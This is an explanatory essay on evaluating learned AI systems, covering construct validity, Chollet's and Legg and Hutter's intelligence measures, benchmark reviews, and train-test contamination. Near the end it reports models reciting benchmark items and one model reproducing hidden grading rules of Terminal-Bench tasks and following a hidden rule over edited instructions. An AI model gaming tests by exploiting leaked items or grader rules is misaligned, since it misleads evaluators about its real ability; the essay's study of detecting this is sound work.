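# How to evaluate AI systems that learn their tasks

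## What changes when a system has learned its task

Evaluating an AI system means giving it tasks under known conditions and drawing conclusions from the results. For decades, most of the systems tested were programmed systems, in which people had written out how the system would solve the task. A tax calculator is one, and so for the most part was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A learned system acquires its way of solving tasks from data, feedback or experience. Examples include the large language models behind today's chatbots and a network trained on labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs.

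What a score is evidence of depends on where the system's method came from. In *AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey of the field's testing methods, José Hernández-Orallo remarks that Deep Blue's research team, with the help of a powerful computer, really defeated Kasparov. He also distinguishes white-box evaluation, where the evaluator works out performance by reading the program, from black-box evaluation, where behaviour is the only evidence. Evaluators of learned systems are mostly confined to the black box, because nobody wrote the method down and the weights that hold it (the numbers that training adjusts) cannot be read like a program. Besides behaviour, they can use whatever they find out about the training.

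### Counting dots, and not counting them

One example is "relative numerousness", a task from animal psychology in which the subject sees two boards with dots on them and has to pick the one with fewer. Psychologists have tried similar tasks on dolphins, sea lions, pigeons, salamanders, elephants and people. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes a version for computers. Each board is a four-by-four grid with a random number of dots, from 1 to 16, and each dot has a random diameter, from a fifth of a cell to a whole cell. A correct choice scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so guessing gives 0.5 on average. Many animal studies treat 80% correct as success.

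A short program solves the task perfectly by finding the shapes, counting them and comparing the counts. Hernández-Orallo also describes a program that never counts the shapes. It samples 100 random points on each board and picks the board where fewer of them land on black. This program scores 0.8675, well above the usual pass mark. Its score falls to 0.8495 with 50 points per board, 0.746 with ten and 0.575 with one.

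Judging the number of dots by darkness works because more dots usually means more black. It fails when the board with more dots has less black. Five dots with a diameter of 0.3 cells cover a total of about 0.35 cells (5 × π/4 × 0.3²), while three dots with a diameter of 0.9 cells cover about 1.9. Given that pair, the darkness program picks the board with five dots nearly every time.

The boards can illustrate the basic terms of testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems, such as a thousand pairs of boards worth one point each. The construct is the ability or property that the test is meant to measure, which here is the judgement of number. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) takes the term from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, and stresses that a construct is unobservable. We can observe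 only choices between boards. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given conclusion drawn from a score, so the same score can be valid grounds for one conclusion but not for another.

Validity is easy to confuse with reliability. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, describes reliable results as replicable and consistent. The darkness program will score about 0.87 again on another thousand boards, so its score is reliable, but that score is not evidence that the program counts. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which deals with language-model benchmarks, lists more specific checks for validity. A test has content validity if its tasks cover every important aspect of the phenomenon, and discriminant validity if its scores don't depend on things the test is not about. A test in which all dots are the same size lacks discriminant validity, because the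 board with fewer dots is always paler.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that there is no reference measurement to check any of this against. It recommends a procedure from Wallach and colleagues, which is to make the loose background concept precise before building the instrument. For example, "number sense" could become "picks the smaller of two sets of 1 to 16 objects, whatever their sizes," which is precise enough to test. The paper also cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks and concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless because they lack evidence of validity. That seems too harsh as a general verdict, because a benchmark that measures "reasoning" poorly may still be useful to someone who needs exactly the tasks in it.

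A system learns from examples called training data, and evaluators score it on examples called test data. If the two sets are the same, the system can succeed by memorizing the answers. Hernández-Orallo notes that with a single pair of boards, the complete solution can be "choose the left board". Evaluators therefore keep a held-out set of test tasks that neither the system nor its developers get to work with beforehand.

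Animal psychologists follow the same practice. *Understanding of the concept of numerically "less" by bottlenose dolphins (Tursiops truncatus)* (2005) trained dolphins on a few comparisons, such as 2 against 6 and 3 against 7, and then tested them on all 28 pairings of the numbers 1 to 8. The dolphins chose the smaller number far more often than they would have by chance.

### What the same perfect score supports

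Suppose a counting program, a dolphin and a network trained on dots each choose correctly on 200 new pairs of boards. If the pairs are a random sample, then for each of the three, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the error rate on boards of this kind is below about 1.5%. The conclusions about other kinds of boards differ among the three.

The program's score adds little to what its code already shows. Anyone can read in the code that it counts shapes, and can work out whether it would handle 40 dots, or triangles. The score is no evidence that the program could learn a new rule, such as "choose the board with more dots", because a programmer would have to change the code. Learning a method is different from applying it, and Hernández-Orallo traces much confusion to evaluators scoring task performance in the same way whichever of the two they care about.

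Researchers who test a dolphin are usually interested in its learning. Nobody built the rule into the animal, and the trainer knows which boards it practised on. But the evaluator has to rule out cues that vary with number, such as a board's overall darkness. *Continuous or discrete magnitudes?* describes an experiment by Pisa and Agrillo in which cats learned to choose three dots over two when all the dots were the same size. Once the experimenters controlled for total surface area, the cats fell to chance. They may have relied on area alone, or on area and number together. Kilian, Yaman and colleagues tested a dolphin with similar controls. It still discriminated by number, and later succeeded with numbers outside the range of its training. A perfect score backed by such controls supports a fairly broad conclusion about the animal.

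The network is the awkward case. Wu, Zhang and Shu (2018), in *Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity*, trained a seven-layer network to name the number of white circles, from one to six, on a black background. (Naming a number is a slightly different task from comparing boards, but the same question arises.) They made the number of circles independent of their total area, which closed off the darkness shortcut. On new images of the same kind the network was almost perfect. Then they changed the images:

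| Change to the test images | Result |
|---|---|
| Sizes vary 50% more than in training | still 0.96 or better up to four circles, 0.55 for six |
| Squares in place of circles | 0.76 on average |
| Triangles in place of circles | 0.45 on average |
| Colours of circles and background swapped | 0.42 on average |

With triangles, the network mostly overcounted by one, and it labeled a single triangle as two in 67% of cases. Its near-perfect score was therefore evidence about how it handled white circles of certain sizes, and very little evidence that it had learned number. Randomly splitting one pool of images into training and test sets could not have revealed this, because both sets would contain the same kinds of images. The dolphins' test went further because it included comparisons absent from training.

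Wu and colleagues blamed the failure on deep learning itself, but one small network from 2018, trained only on circles, is too little evidence for that conclusion. When they trained a network on varied shapes and gave it the outlines of the objects, accuracy for each number rose to between 0.79 and 1. By then people had programmed part of the solution, so the score reflected their work as well as the network's learning.

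Much larger learned systems present the same difficulty. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine recent vision-language models, which take in both images and text, count black dots. They report that every model was at ceiling up to four dots. They also estimated each model's counting range, the largest number up to which its fitted accuracy stays at 80% or more. Most of the models had a range of 6 or 7 dots, and two Gemini models reached about 150. (The estimate for Grok 4.20 was 3, which seems inconsistent with the ceiling at four, but its margin of error runs up to 20.) A benchmark that stopped at four dots would have shown no difference between systems whose ranges differ twentyfold. With a conventional counting program, an evaluator could have found the range by reading the code.

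### Evaluating tasks and evaluating abilities

Whether any of this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A laboratory that buys software to count cells under a microscope needs its error rate on the laboratory's own slides. Whether the software has a general grasp of number is beside the point. Hernández-Orallo calls this task-oriented evaluation and gives it a simple form:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

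Here π is the system, M is the set of tasks, p(μ) is the weight of task μ, and E[R(π, μ)] is the system's expected result on that task. The sum runs over all tasks in M, so Φ is a weighted average. An evaluator can also measure worst-case performance by taking the minimum expected result over M. With pairs of boards as the tasks, the darkness program averages 0.87, but its worst case is close to zero. Choosing p requires particular care for a learned system, because training tends to fit the system to whatever was common in its training data. If the test uses the same weights, rare cases have little effect on the average.

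Hernández-Orallo sorts task-oriented tests into three kinds. In human discrimination, people act as judges or as the standard of comparison. Examples are the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and BotPrize, a contest for the most human-seeming player in a shooting game. Problem benchmarks are collections of problems with a scoring rule, such as sets of translation texts or Atari games. In peer confrontation, systems play each other, as in computer chess or robot football, and a rating such as Elo turns wins and losses into a score relative to their opponents.

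Preparation can inflate results in Turing tests, matches against opponents and problem benchmarks. A model trained on human conversation has in effect rehearsed for a Turing test. A player can specialise in the opponents it expects to meet. Problem benchmarks are open to what Hernández-Orallo calls the "big switch", in which the system recognises the problem and applies a ready-made solution. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of under a thousand lines that worked this way. Hernández-Orallo's slides *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation* (2014) describe it as a third-year student project. It averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, within the normal human range, but nobody concluded that it had near-average intelligence. For a person, the inference from an IQ score to intelligence rests on a century of studies of people and on the secrecy of professional tests, which prevents practice, and neither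 applied to the program.

Ability-oriented evaluation aims to measure the cognitive abilities behind a system's performance. Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property of an individual, not of a particular task, that makes good performance possible across many information-processing tasks. Tasks are the instruments of measurement, and abilities are the constructs being measured. He wants such evaluation for machines that do "tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". In 2014 he noted that there were few general systems to try it on. That is no longer an obstacle, since the nine models in the dot-counting study are general-purpose systems.

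The difficulties he listed remain. Somebody has to decide which abilities there are; his later proposal, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, has fourteen. Psychologists also worked out which test items indicate which ability by studying humans, so the same items may indicate something else in a machine. The two approaches differ only by degree, since a set of tasks can be as narrow or as wide as the evaluator likes. A learned system needs an ability-oriented evaluation only when somebody wants to predict its results on tasks outside the test.

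### Where the learning happens

A current system can learn at three points, and learning at each point can invalidate an assumption that evaluators used to make with little thought.

Pretraining is long training on a large, general body of text or images, before developers shape the system for particular uses. Because of it, evaluators cannot safely assume that a test is new to the system. The dolphin's trainer had a record of its lessons with dots, but few evaluators know everything in the pretraining data. The data may include similar tasks or even the test items themselves (known as contamination).

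A network can also score well on a task without having learned the skill in pretraining. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared an image-recognition network pretrained on photographs with an identical network with random weights. They trained a simple classifier on each network's internal activity to pick the board with more dots. The random network reached 84.5% and the pretrained one 85.4%, so both exceeded the animal researchers' 80% mark. Pretraining showed a clear benefit only on a harder comparison, where the board with the higher proportion of white dots had fewer white dots. There the random network stayed at chance, with 49.9%, and the pretrained one reached 60.6%.

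After pretraining, developers train their models further on examples of good answers, people's ratings, or exercises that a computer can mark. Each developer does this differently, so evaluators can't assume that the systems they compare had equal preparation. For example, two models might have the same pretraining, but only one then practises on ten thousand counting exercises. It scores 95% and the other scores 85%. The practice alone may explain the gap, and the scores don't show which model would do better if both had practised. Cho and colleagues avoided this problem on a small scale by training the same kind of classifier for both networks.

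A system can also learn during the test, from the text in its context, from notes it stores, or through changes to its weights, so the evaluator can't assume that it stays the same throughout. In one task from *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, the agent must produce a long fixed text that it receives only after each attempt. An agent with a good memory fails the first trial and succeeds on the rest, so it averages 0.9 over ten trials. If the evaluator resets it after every trial, it averages 0. Both scores are correct, but only the first includes learning, and readers can't tell which one they have unless the evaluator reports the resets. Some researchers care most about this improvement. François Chollet, for example, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

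### The order of the steps

An evaluator can deal with these disturbances, but the order matters because early choices limit what later work can repair. For example, careful statistics cannot fix a benchmark if nobody has defined what it is meant to measure.

1. Decide which conclusion the score has to support, and whether it concerns a task, an ability or the learning itself.
2. Find out what the system's training data contained, and keep the test items out of them.
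3. Decide whether the systems need equal practice before a comparison, and provide it if they do.
4. If the conclusion concerns learning, measure the improvement along with the experience that produced it.
5. Fix the test setup, including memory and resets, and repeat the runs to see how much the results vary.
6. Check by changing the tasks, as Wu and colleagues did with their triangles, whether a pass or a failure reflects the construct.
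7. Before using older results, establish how the earlier evaluators handled these same matters.
8. Only then put results from different systems or years on one scale.

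## Deciding what the score should measure

A score can measure skill on a specific task, an ability that shows across many tasks, or how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The right choice depends on what people will use the score to decide.

| Target | A decision it serves | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at a named task | Whether to use the system for a known job that will stay much the same | Results on a fair sample of that job, under working conditions |
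| An ability across tasks | Whether to rely on the system for work that nobody can list in advance | Results on varied, unfamiliar tasks, and grounds for thinking that they reflect the ability |
| Efficiency at acquiring skills | Which system to choose when the jobs keep changing | Improvement on new tasks, with a record of the knowledge and practice behind it |

Hernández-Orallo counts programming in Python and playing the guitar as skills, which people use their abilities to acquire. Skill at one task can be a poor predictor of skill at even a similar task. Computers became better than any human at chess in the late 1990s, but they needed about 20 more years to match people at Go, and the Go programs worked in a completely different way.

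### How developers can buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that a test of skill alone reveals little about intelligence, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like. One way is to build in knowledge, as Sanghi and Dowe did with their program for IQ tests.

Developers can also raise a system's skill by giving it more practice. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores situations together with a good action for each. Given a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. If the developers can generate unlimited training data, as they can for any video game, they can fill the table densely enough to reach any level of play, but the program never gets better at handling something different.

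He saw the same pattern in OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

We tend to overlook this because we can usually infer intelligence from skill in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that are useful elsewhere too. A machine may have reached the same level in another way. But Chollet's argument doesn't show that a heavily trained system learns badly. Such a system may also pick up new things quickly, and we can't tell whether it does from its score on the task it practised.

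### New to the system, and new to its developers

Chollet loosely defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before. He distinguishes system-centric generalisation, where the situation need only be new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, where it must be new to the developers as well.

Suppose an engineer studies 1,000 photographs and writes rules for telling cats from dogs. The finished program has never processed them, so they are new to it in the system-centric sense. But they are useless as a test because the engineer fitted the rules to them. Chollet therefore treats the developer as part of the system. The same reasoning applies to learned systems whose developers know the benchmark and can choose training data to suit it. Adding more tasks doesn't help if the developers know them all in advance, a criticism Chollet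 makes of benchmarks that bundle many language tasks or games.

Chollet also grades generalisation by how far the new situation lies from the old ones:

- **None.** A program that plays noughts and crosses by going through every possible position never meets anything uncertain.
- **Local.** A classifier trained on many photographs of cats and dogs sorts new photographs of the same kind.
- **Broad.** A robot walks into a kitchen it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. It has to deal with things its makers did not foresee, within one area of activity.
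- **Extreme.** A person takes on an entirely new task that shares only abstract features with anything they have done before.

In 2019 Chollet doubted that any AI system had reached broad generalisation. The field has changed since then, but his grades of generalisation are still useful for choosing test tasks. For example, a random sample of held-out photographs tests only local generalisation.

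### Chollet's measure, term by term

Chollet turns these ideas into a formula using algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. H(s) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs s. A string of a trillion zeros has a small H, because a short loop can print it. H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that produces s from input t, so it measures how much of the information in s is missing from t.

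For a given task and a level of skill that counts as solving it, S is the shortest program that reaches this level on the test, and R is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. I₀ is the learning system before training starts.

**Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution still missing for someone who has both the starting system and the best summary of the training examples:

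GD = H(S | R, I₀) / H(S)

Chollet's wording describes generalisation difficulty (GD) as the share that is "explained", but his formula gives the share left over. GD is zero if the simplest rule that fits the training examples also passes the test. He illustrates this with two training points on a line, −0.75 labelled False and 0.15 labelled True. A very short rule, "True if x is above zero", fits both but fails on the test point, −0.1, which is labelled True. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. The version with I₀ is the developer-aware one, because anything the developers built in no longer counts as missing.

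**Priors** are the share of the solution that the system contains before training:

P = [H(S) − H(S | I₀)] / H(S)

Only relevant knowledge counts. A chess learner that also stores facts about birds loses almost nothing for it.

**Experience** adds up what each training step could have taught the system. I_t is the system at step t, and d_t is the data it receives there:

E = Σ [H(S | I_t) − H(S | I_t, d_t)] / H(S)

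Information counts only if it is relevant to the task and new to the system at that moment. If a fast learner absorbs everything in the first ten steps of a 100-step course, the remaining 90 add nothing to its total. For a slow learner that needs all 100 steps, all 100 count.

The measure of intelligence is then an average over all the tasks in a chosen scope:

Intelligence = average of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

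Here θ is the level of skill required and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of that course. Courses that end in failure contribute nothing, so a system that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit.

Some invented numbers show how the ratio behaves. Suppose that S is 1,000 bits long, and that three learners all reach the required skill every time:

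| Learner | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Slow learner with the same start | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Learner with most of the solution built in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The three would score equally on a skill test. The slow learner falls behind because it had to see much of the information more than once. The learner with built-in knowledge received the least training, but its developers had left at most 100 bits for it to learn, so its generalisation difficulty cannot exceed 0.1.

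### An earlier formula, and why nobody can compute either

Twelve years before Chollet, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure based on performance across all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

π is the agent (the system under test) and μ is an environment, such as a game that hands out rewards. V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect there, which never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, the same quantity as Chollet's H. Every extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 as much.

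The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10. Legg and Hutter point out that 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers but continues with 58. An agent that expects simple patterns does well in simple environments, which carry the most weight.

Deep Blue would get a very low score on this measure, because chess is one environment with a small weight and the machine can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter agree with Chollet on that point, but they differ on whether the source of competence matters. Universal intelligence puts no limits on the agent's inner workings, so knowledge that a developer built in counts as much as knowledge that the agent learned. Chollet's ratio gives less credit for built-in knowledge.

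Neither quantity can be computed exactly, because both depend on the length of a shortest program. Finding a program that prints a given string proves only that the shortest such program is no longer than that one. To prove that it is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run on and on, and no general method can tell which will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter's sum also has infinitely many terms. Chollet's measure would require, for example, the shortest program that tells cats from dogs, which nobody has.

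Legg and Hutter suggest an approximation that tests an agent on a large sample of environments and replaces K with a measure that is computable because it also counts running time. Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure to grade letter puzzles in his C-Test. For example, the series "a, d, g, j" has complexity 9, and harder series have higher values.

Chollet uses his formula mainly as a guide to designing comparisons. He recommends picking tasks all the systems can learn, fixing a skill level they can all reach, making sure they start with similar knowledge, and comparing how much experience each needs. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows this approach by counting the moves a player needs in unfamiliar games.

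### Objections to measuring efficiency

Many users care only about skill, like the laboratory that needs its cells counted. Chollet agrees that task performance is the right measure if handling the task as specified is the system's whole purpose. Measuring only skill becomes a problem when the job departs from its specification. Chollet reports that winning models from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, are often too specialised to use on the real version of the problem. The case for measuring only skill is therefore stronger when the job is stable, and the user usually knows more about that than the evaluator does.

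Another difficulty is that nobody knows how to count priors. Chollet admits that fully quantifying them would be impractical, so he wants to compare only systems with similar priors and to have each benchmark list the knowledge it assumes. That works well for comparing two training methods on copies of the same network, but badly for comparing two commercial language models. If experience is counted only from the start of the test, everything a model learned in pretraining counts as a prior, and outsiders can't list what the pretraining included. An evaluator can still report how many examples each model needed on a new task, which is useful to a buyer. But this doesn't measure efficiency in Chollet's sense, because one model may have started much closer to the solution.

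Any average also depends on the choice of tasks. Suppose system A scores 90 on coding and 50 on translation, and system B scores 60 and 80. With equal weights they tie at 70. A leads 78 to 66 if coding gets 70% of the weight, and B leads 74 to 62 if translation does. Legg and Hutter hoped to settle the weights with Occam's razor, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that appeal as a basis for their definition. Chollet thinks some choice is unavoidable. He cites a theorem that all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so one method can be better than another only over a chosen range. He makes the choice explicit through the scope and the values ω, which he calls subjective. The practical answer is to publish the weights along with the result for each task, so readers can apply their own.

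*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence is only efficiency at acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet, who defines intelligence as this efficiency, says his is not the one true definition. An evaluator can avoid this dispute by reporting "examples needed to reach 80%" without calling it a measure of intelligence.

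### What a benchmark needs to support its target

After choosing what to measure, the evaluator has to show that the benchmark measures it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels of measurement: the loose concept, its precise version, the instruments, and the individual measurements. They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to skip the precise version. Without it, when two benchmarks for "reasoning" disagree, nobody can tell whether one is faulty or whether they measure different things.

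Bean and colleagues looked at how common such problems are. For *Measuring what Matters*, they searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. They found that:

- 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions concerned contested concepts, such as harmlessness.
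- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.
- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

The percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences.

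It recommends that the developers of a benchmark state what the concept covers and excludes, and measure any parts separately. They should also control for other demands of the test. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a set format, which a model can get wrong even if it has solved the problem. The questions should also represent the whole range of the task. The AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators, uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a score on it is a poor guide to how well a model solves problems with large numbers.

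The reviewers used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, as an example. Its creators attribute the problems' difficulty to reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but a solver also has to do arithmetic. The reviewers suggest accepting an expression such as 12 × 7 as the answer, so that the scoring program does the arithmetic. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but doubt its validity as a measure of logical reasoning.

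*Measurement to Meaning*, by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), is mainly about that kind of stretch. The further a claim goes beyond the measurement, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen and colleagues call anything directly measurable a criterion, as opposed to a construct. They use GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to show how the need for evidence grows.

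If the claim is that a model can answer questions like those in GPQA, the evaluator has measured that ability directly and needs to show only that the questions cover the subjects properly and that the result holds in other settings. If the claim is about scientific questions in general, the evaluator also needs evidence that GPQA scores predict results on those, for instance on real graduate exams. If the claim is about general reasoning, the target is a construct, so GPQA scores should rise and fall with other measures of reasoning (convergent validity) and should not merely track how many facts a model has memorised (discriminant validity). Salaudeen and colleagues found that the original GPQA paper established neither. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 existing benchmarks.

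A user can sometimes rely on a score without defining the construct it is meant to measure. If scores on olympiad problems reliably predict scores on textbook algebra, someone who cares about textbook algebra can use the olympiad scores, even though people disagree about what mathematical reasoning is. The prediction needs to be rechecked for each new kind of system, because it may have held only for systems trained in a certain way.

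Salaudeen and colleagues also want evaluators to consider the consequences of using a score. Their example is Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. If those benchmarks don't measure the risk, the classification gives a false sense of security.

### One coding score, read three ways

When Anthropic presented Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it used a score on the benchmark SWE-bench as a measure of agentic coding, which is programming that a model carries out over many steps. In a similar but hypothetical case, a model that fixes 350 of 500 bugs in public Python projects would score 70%, with a margin of sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way.

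**As skill at a named task.** A software company wants to know whether to use the model for its routine repairs. The public score of 70% is a good guide only if the company's faults resemble the ones in the test. The company can check directly by taking 100 faults that its programmers have already fixed, restoring the faulty code and letting the model try. If the model repairs 55, the company should plan on a 55% success rate, give or take 10 points, and can ignore the public score. It doesn't need a theory of programming ability or to know how much the model practised.

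**As an ability across tasks.** A research institute wants to know whether the model is good at programming in general, because it can't predict what its staff will ask for next year. Somebody has to define programming ability, perhaps as finding faults, writing new programs and explaining existing ones, in several languages. The 500 repairs cover one part of that in one language. The institute also needs results on the other parts, from tasks the developers did not know about. If the model repairs 70% of the Python faults but completes only 30% of the new programs, a single figure for "programming" would mislead however the institute averaged the results.

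**As efficiency at acquiring skills.** Another company changes its programming tools every few months and wants a model that adapts quickly. The 70% score doesn't show how quickly a model adapts, because it comes from a single point in time and reflects an unknown amount of practice on Python. The company could write a small programming library that exists nowhere else, give two models the same manual, and test them on new problems after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 worked examples. If one model first reaches 70% after 20 examples and the other after 200, the faster one is the better choice for this company, even if the slower one scores higher on the public benchmark. The faster model may not be the more efficient learner, though, because the new library may resemble one it had already practised on. Repeating the test with several libraries built on different principles would make that explanation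 less likely.

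## Keeping the test separate from what the system was trained on

A model that fixes 70% of the bugs in a public benchmark may have seen some of the fixes in training, which would make its score poor evidence of how well it fixes new bugs. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the extreme case by deliberately training a language model on the test questions from nine of the ten parts of HELM-lite, a public collection of language tests. The model had 69 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but it beat the best leaderboard score on all nine parts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, it got 88.5%, while the leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 80.9%. On the tenth part, also multiple choice, it had not seen the questions and got 0%, worse than random guessing would be expected to do.

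Real cases are rarely this clear, because training data can resemble a test to varying degrees. A safeguard that catches word-for-word copies may not work on close variants.

### Four degrees of exposure

Suppose a test contains the question "A train has 12 wagons with 7 seats in each. How many seats are there?" The training data might include:

- **The exact item**, perhaps with its answer.
- **A paraphrase**, such as "Each of a train's 12 wagons seats 7 people. How many can sit down?"
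- **Generated lookalikes.** Someone has used a computer to turn the benchmark's public examples into thousands of similar questions, about 14 buses with 9 seats and so on.
- **Other items of the same form**, such as the word problems in an ordinary school textbook.

| Exposure | What can catch it | What misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact item | Searching the training data, getting the model to recite the item, retesting on reworded or new items | Any search by outsiders who lack the training data |
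| Paraphrase | Retesting on newly written items | Searching for matching text, and sometimes retesting on reworded items |
| Generated lookalikes | A private test set deliberately unlike the public examples | Text search, ordinary private sets, new items of the same kind |
| Other items of the same form | Nothing | Every safeguard |

Training data is contaminated if it contains test items or paraphrases of them. Training on similar problems or textbook problems is training on the test task, which means using knowledge of the kind of task tested but not the test items themselves. Whether that is a fault depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude.

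### Searching for copies

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. Developers usually look for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or word pieces) that occur in both. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that n-gram matching misses paraphrases, summaries and translations. It also picks up stock phrases. A match on "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list" suggests that the data contains law-school entrance exams, but not that it contains the question being tested.

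Unless the training data is public, only the developer can search it for test material. Zhang and colleagues looked at the flagship models of 30 developers as of September 2024 and found enough information about overlap for nine. Four had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published an analysis of overlap. Zhang and colleagues want developers to publish overlap figures whenever they report a score on a public test, much as statisticians publish margins of error. That would help, but developers measure overlap so differently that the figures for two models are hard to compare.

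They also recount a case where such figures would have been useful. OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and said there was no contamination. An outsider then found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the recent ones.

Outsiders can test whether a model has memorised a benchmark. They can give it the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word, or check whether it assigns the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one. Some benchmark makers also include a canary string, a unique code that lets developers filter out the files and that a model should be unable to produce unless it was trained on them. But developers can train a model not to reveal its training data, and copies of a benchmark often lack the code, so a clean result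 from these checks is weak evidence that the model was not trained on the test.

Evidence of leakage is much stronger when a model writes out test items that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models (models fresh from pretraining) some solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. It counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, including a typing error in one of them, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K.

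The researchers then marked every recited item as wrong and recalculated the averages over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE fell from first of the four models, with 85.2, to last, with 68.6. The lower figure is not a reliable estimate of its score without contamination. ERNIE recited all but six of the HumanEval problems, so this rule capped its score there at 3.7%, which is what it got. On the GSM8K problems it did not recite, the published figures imply that it was right about 86% of the time, against 91% on the whole set, but it may have trained on those problems too. The recitations are convincing evidence that ERNIE trained on test items, but they don't show how much this raised its score.

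The number of times a test appears in the training data also matters. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers pretrained small models on data containing 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models benefited more at any number of copies.

A model can also learn how a test is marked. Terminal-Bench gives models tasks to do on a command line and marks the results with tests the models cannot see. One task is to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. When *Benchleaking* had Kimi K3.1 Pro list its instructions, the list included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the real instructions don't mention them. A music student could guess the usual ranges, so one match proves little. But an automatic judge found hidden rules in the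 model's lists for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. In an earlier study of Kimi K3.1, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the model still applied the hidden rule.

### Private sets and new items

An evaluator who can't inspect the training data can use test items that were never in it. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, keeps its test set private and publishes only illustrative examples. Everyone else then has to trust the keeper's judgement that the questions are sound. Private questions also still reach the developer if the model being tested runs on the developer's servers. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore splits the private games of ARC-AGI-3 into two sets of 55. It uses one set to test models over the internet, accepting a small risk of leaks, and shares the other with very few partners.

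Newly written items don't need to be secret at first, but they can soon end up in training data. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets so quickly that developers have trouble keeping them out of later training data. Some benchmark makers therefore keep adding items. SWE-bench-Live gets new software-repair tasks every month, and *SWE-rebench* (2025) automated the collection of such tasks. But whether a task is new depends on the model being tested. The 300 SWE-bench-Live tasks used in *Kimi-Dev* (2025) date from October 2024 to March 2025, so a model built in 2026 could have trained on all of them.

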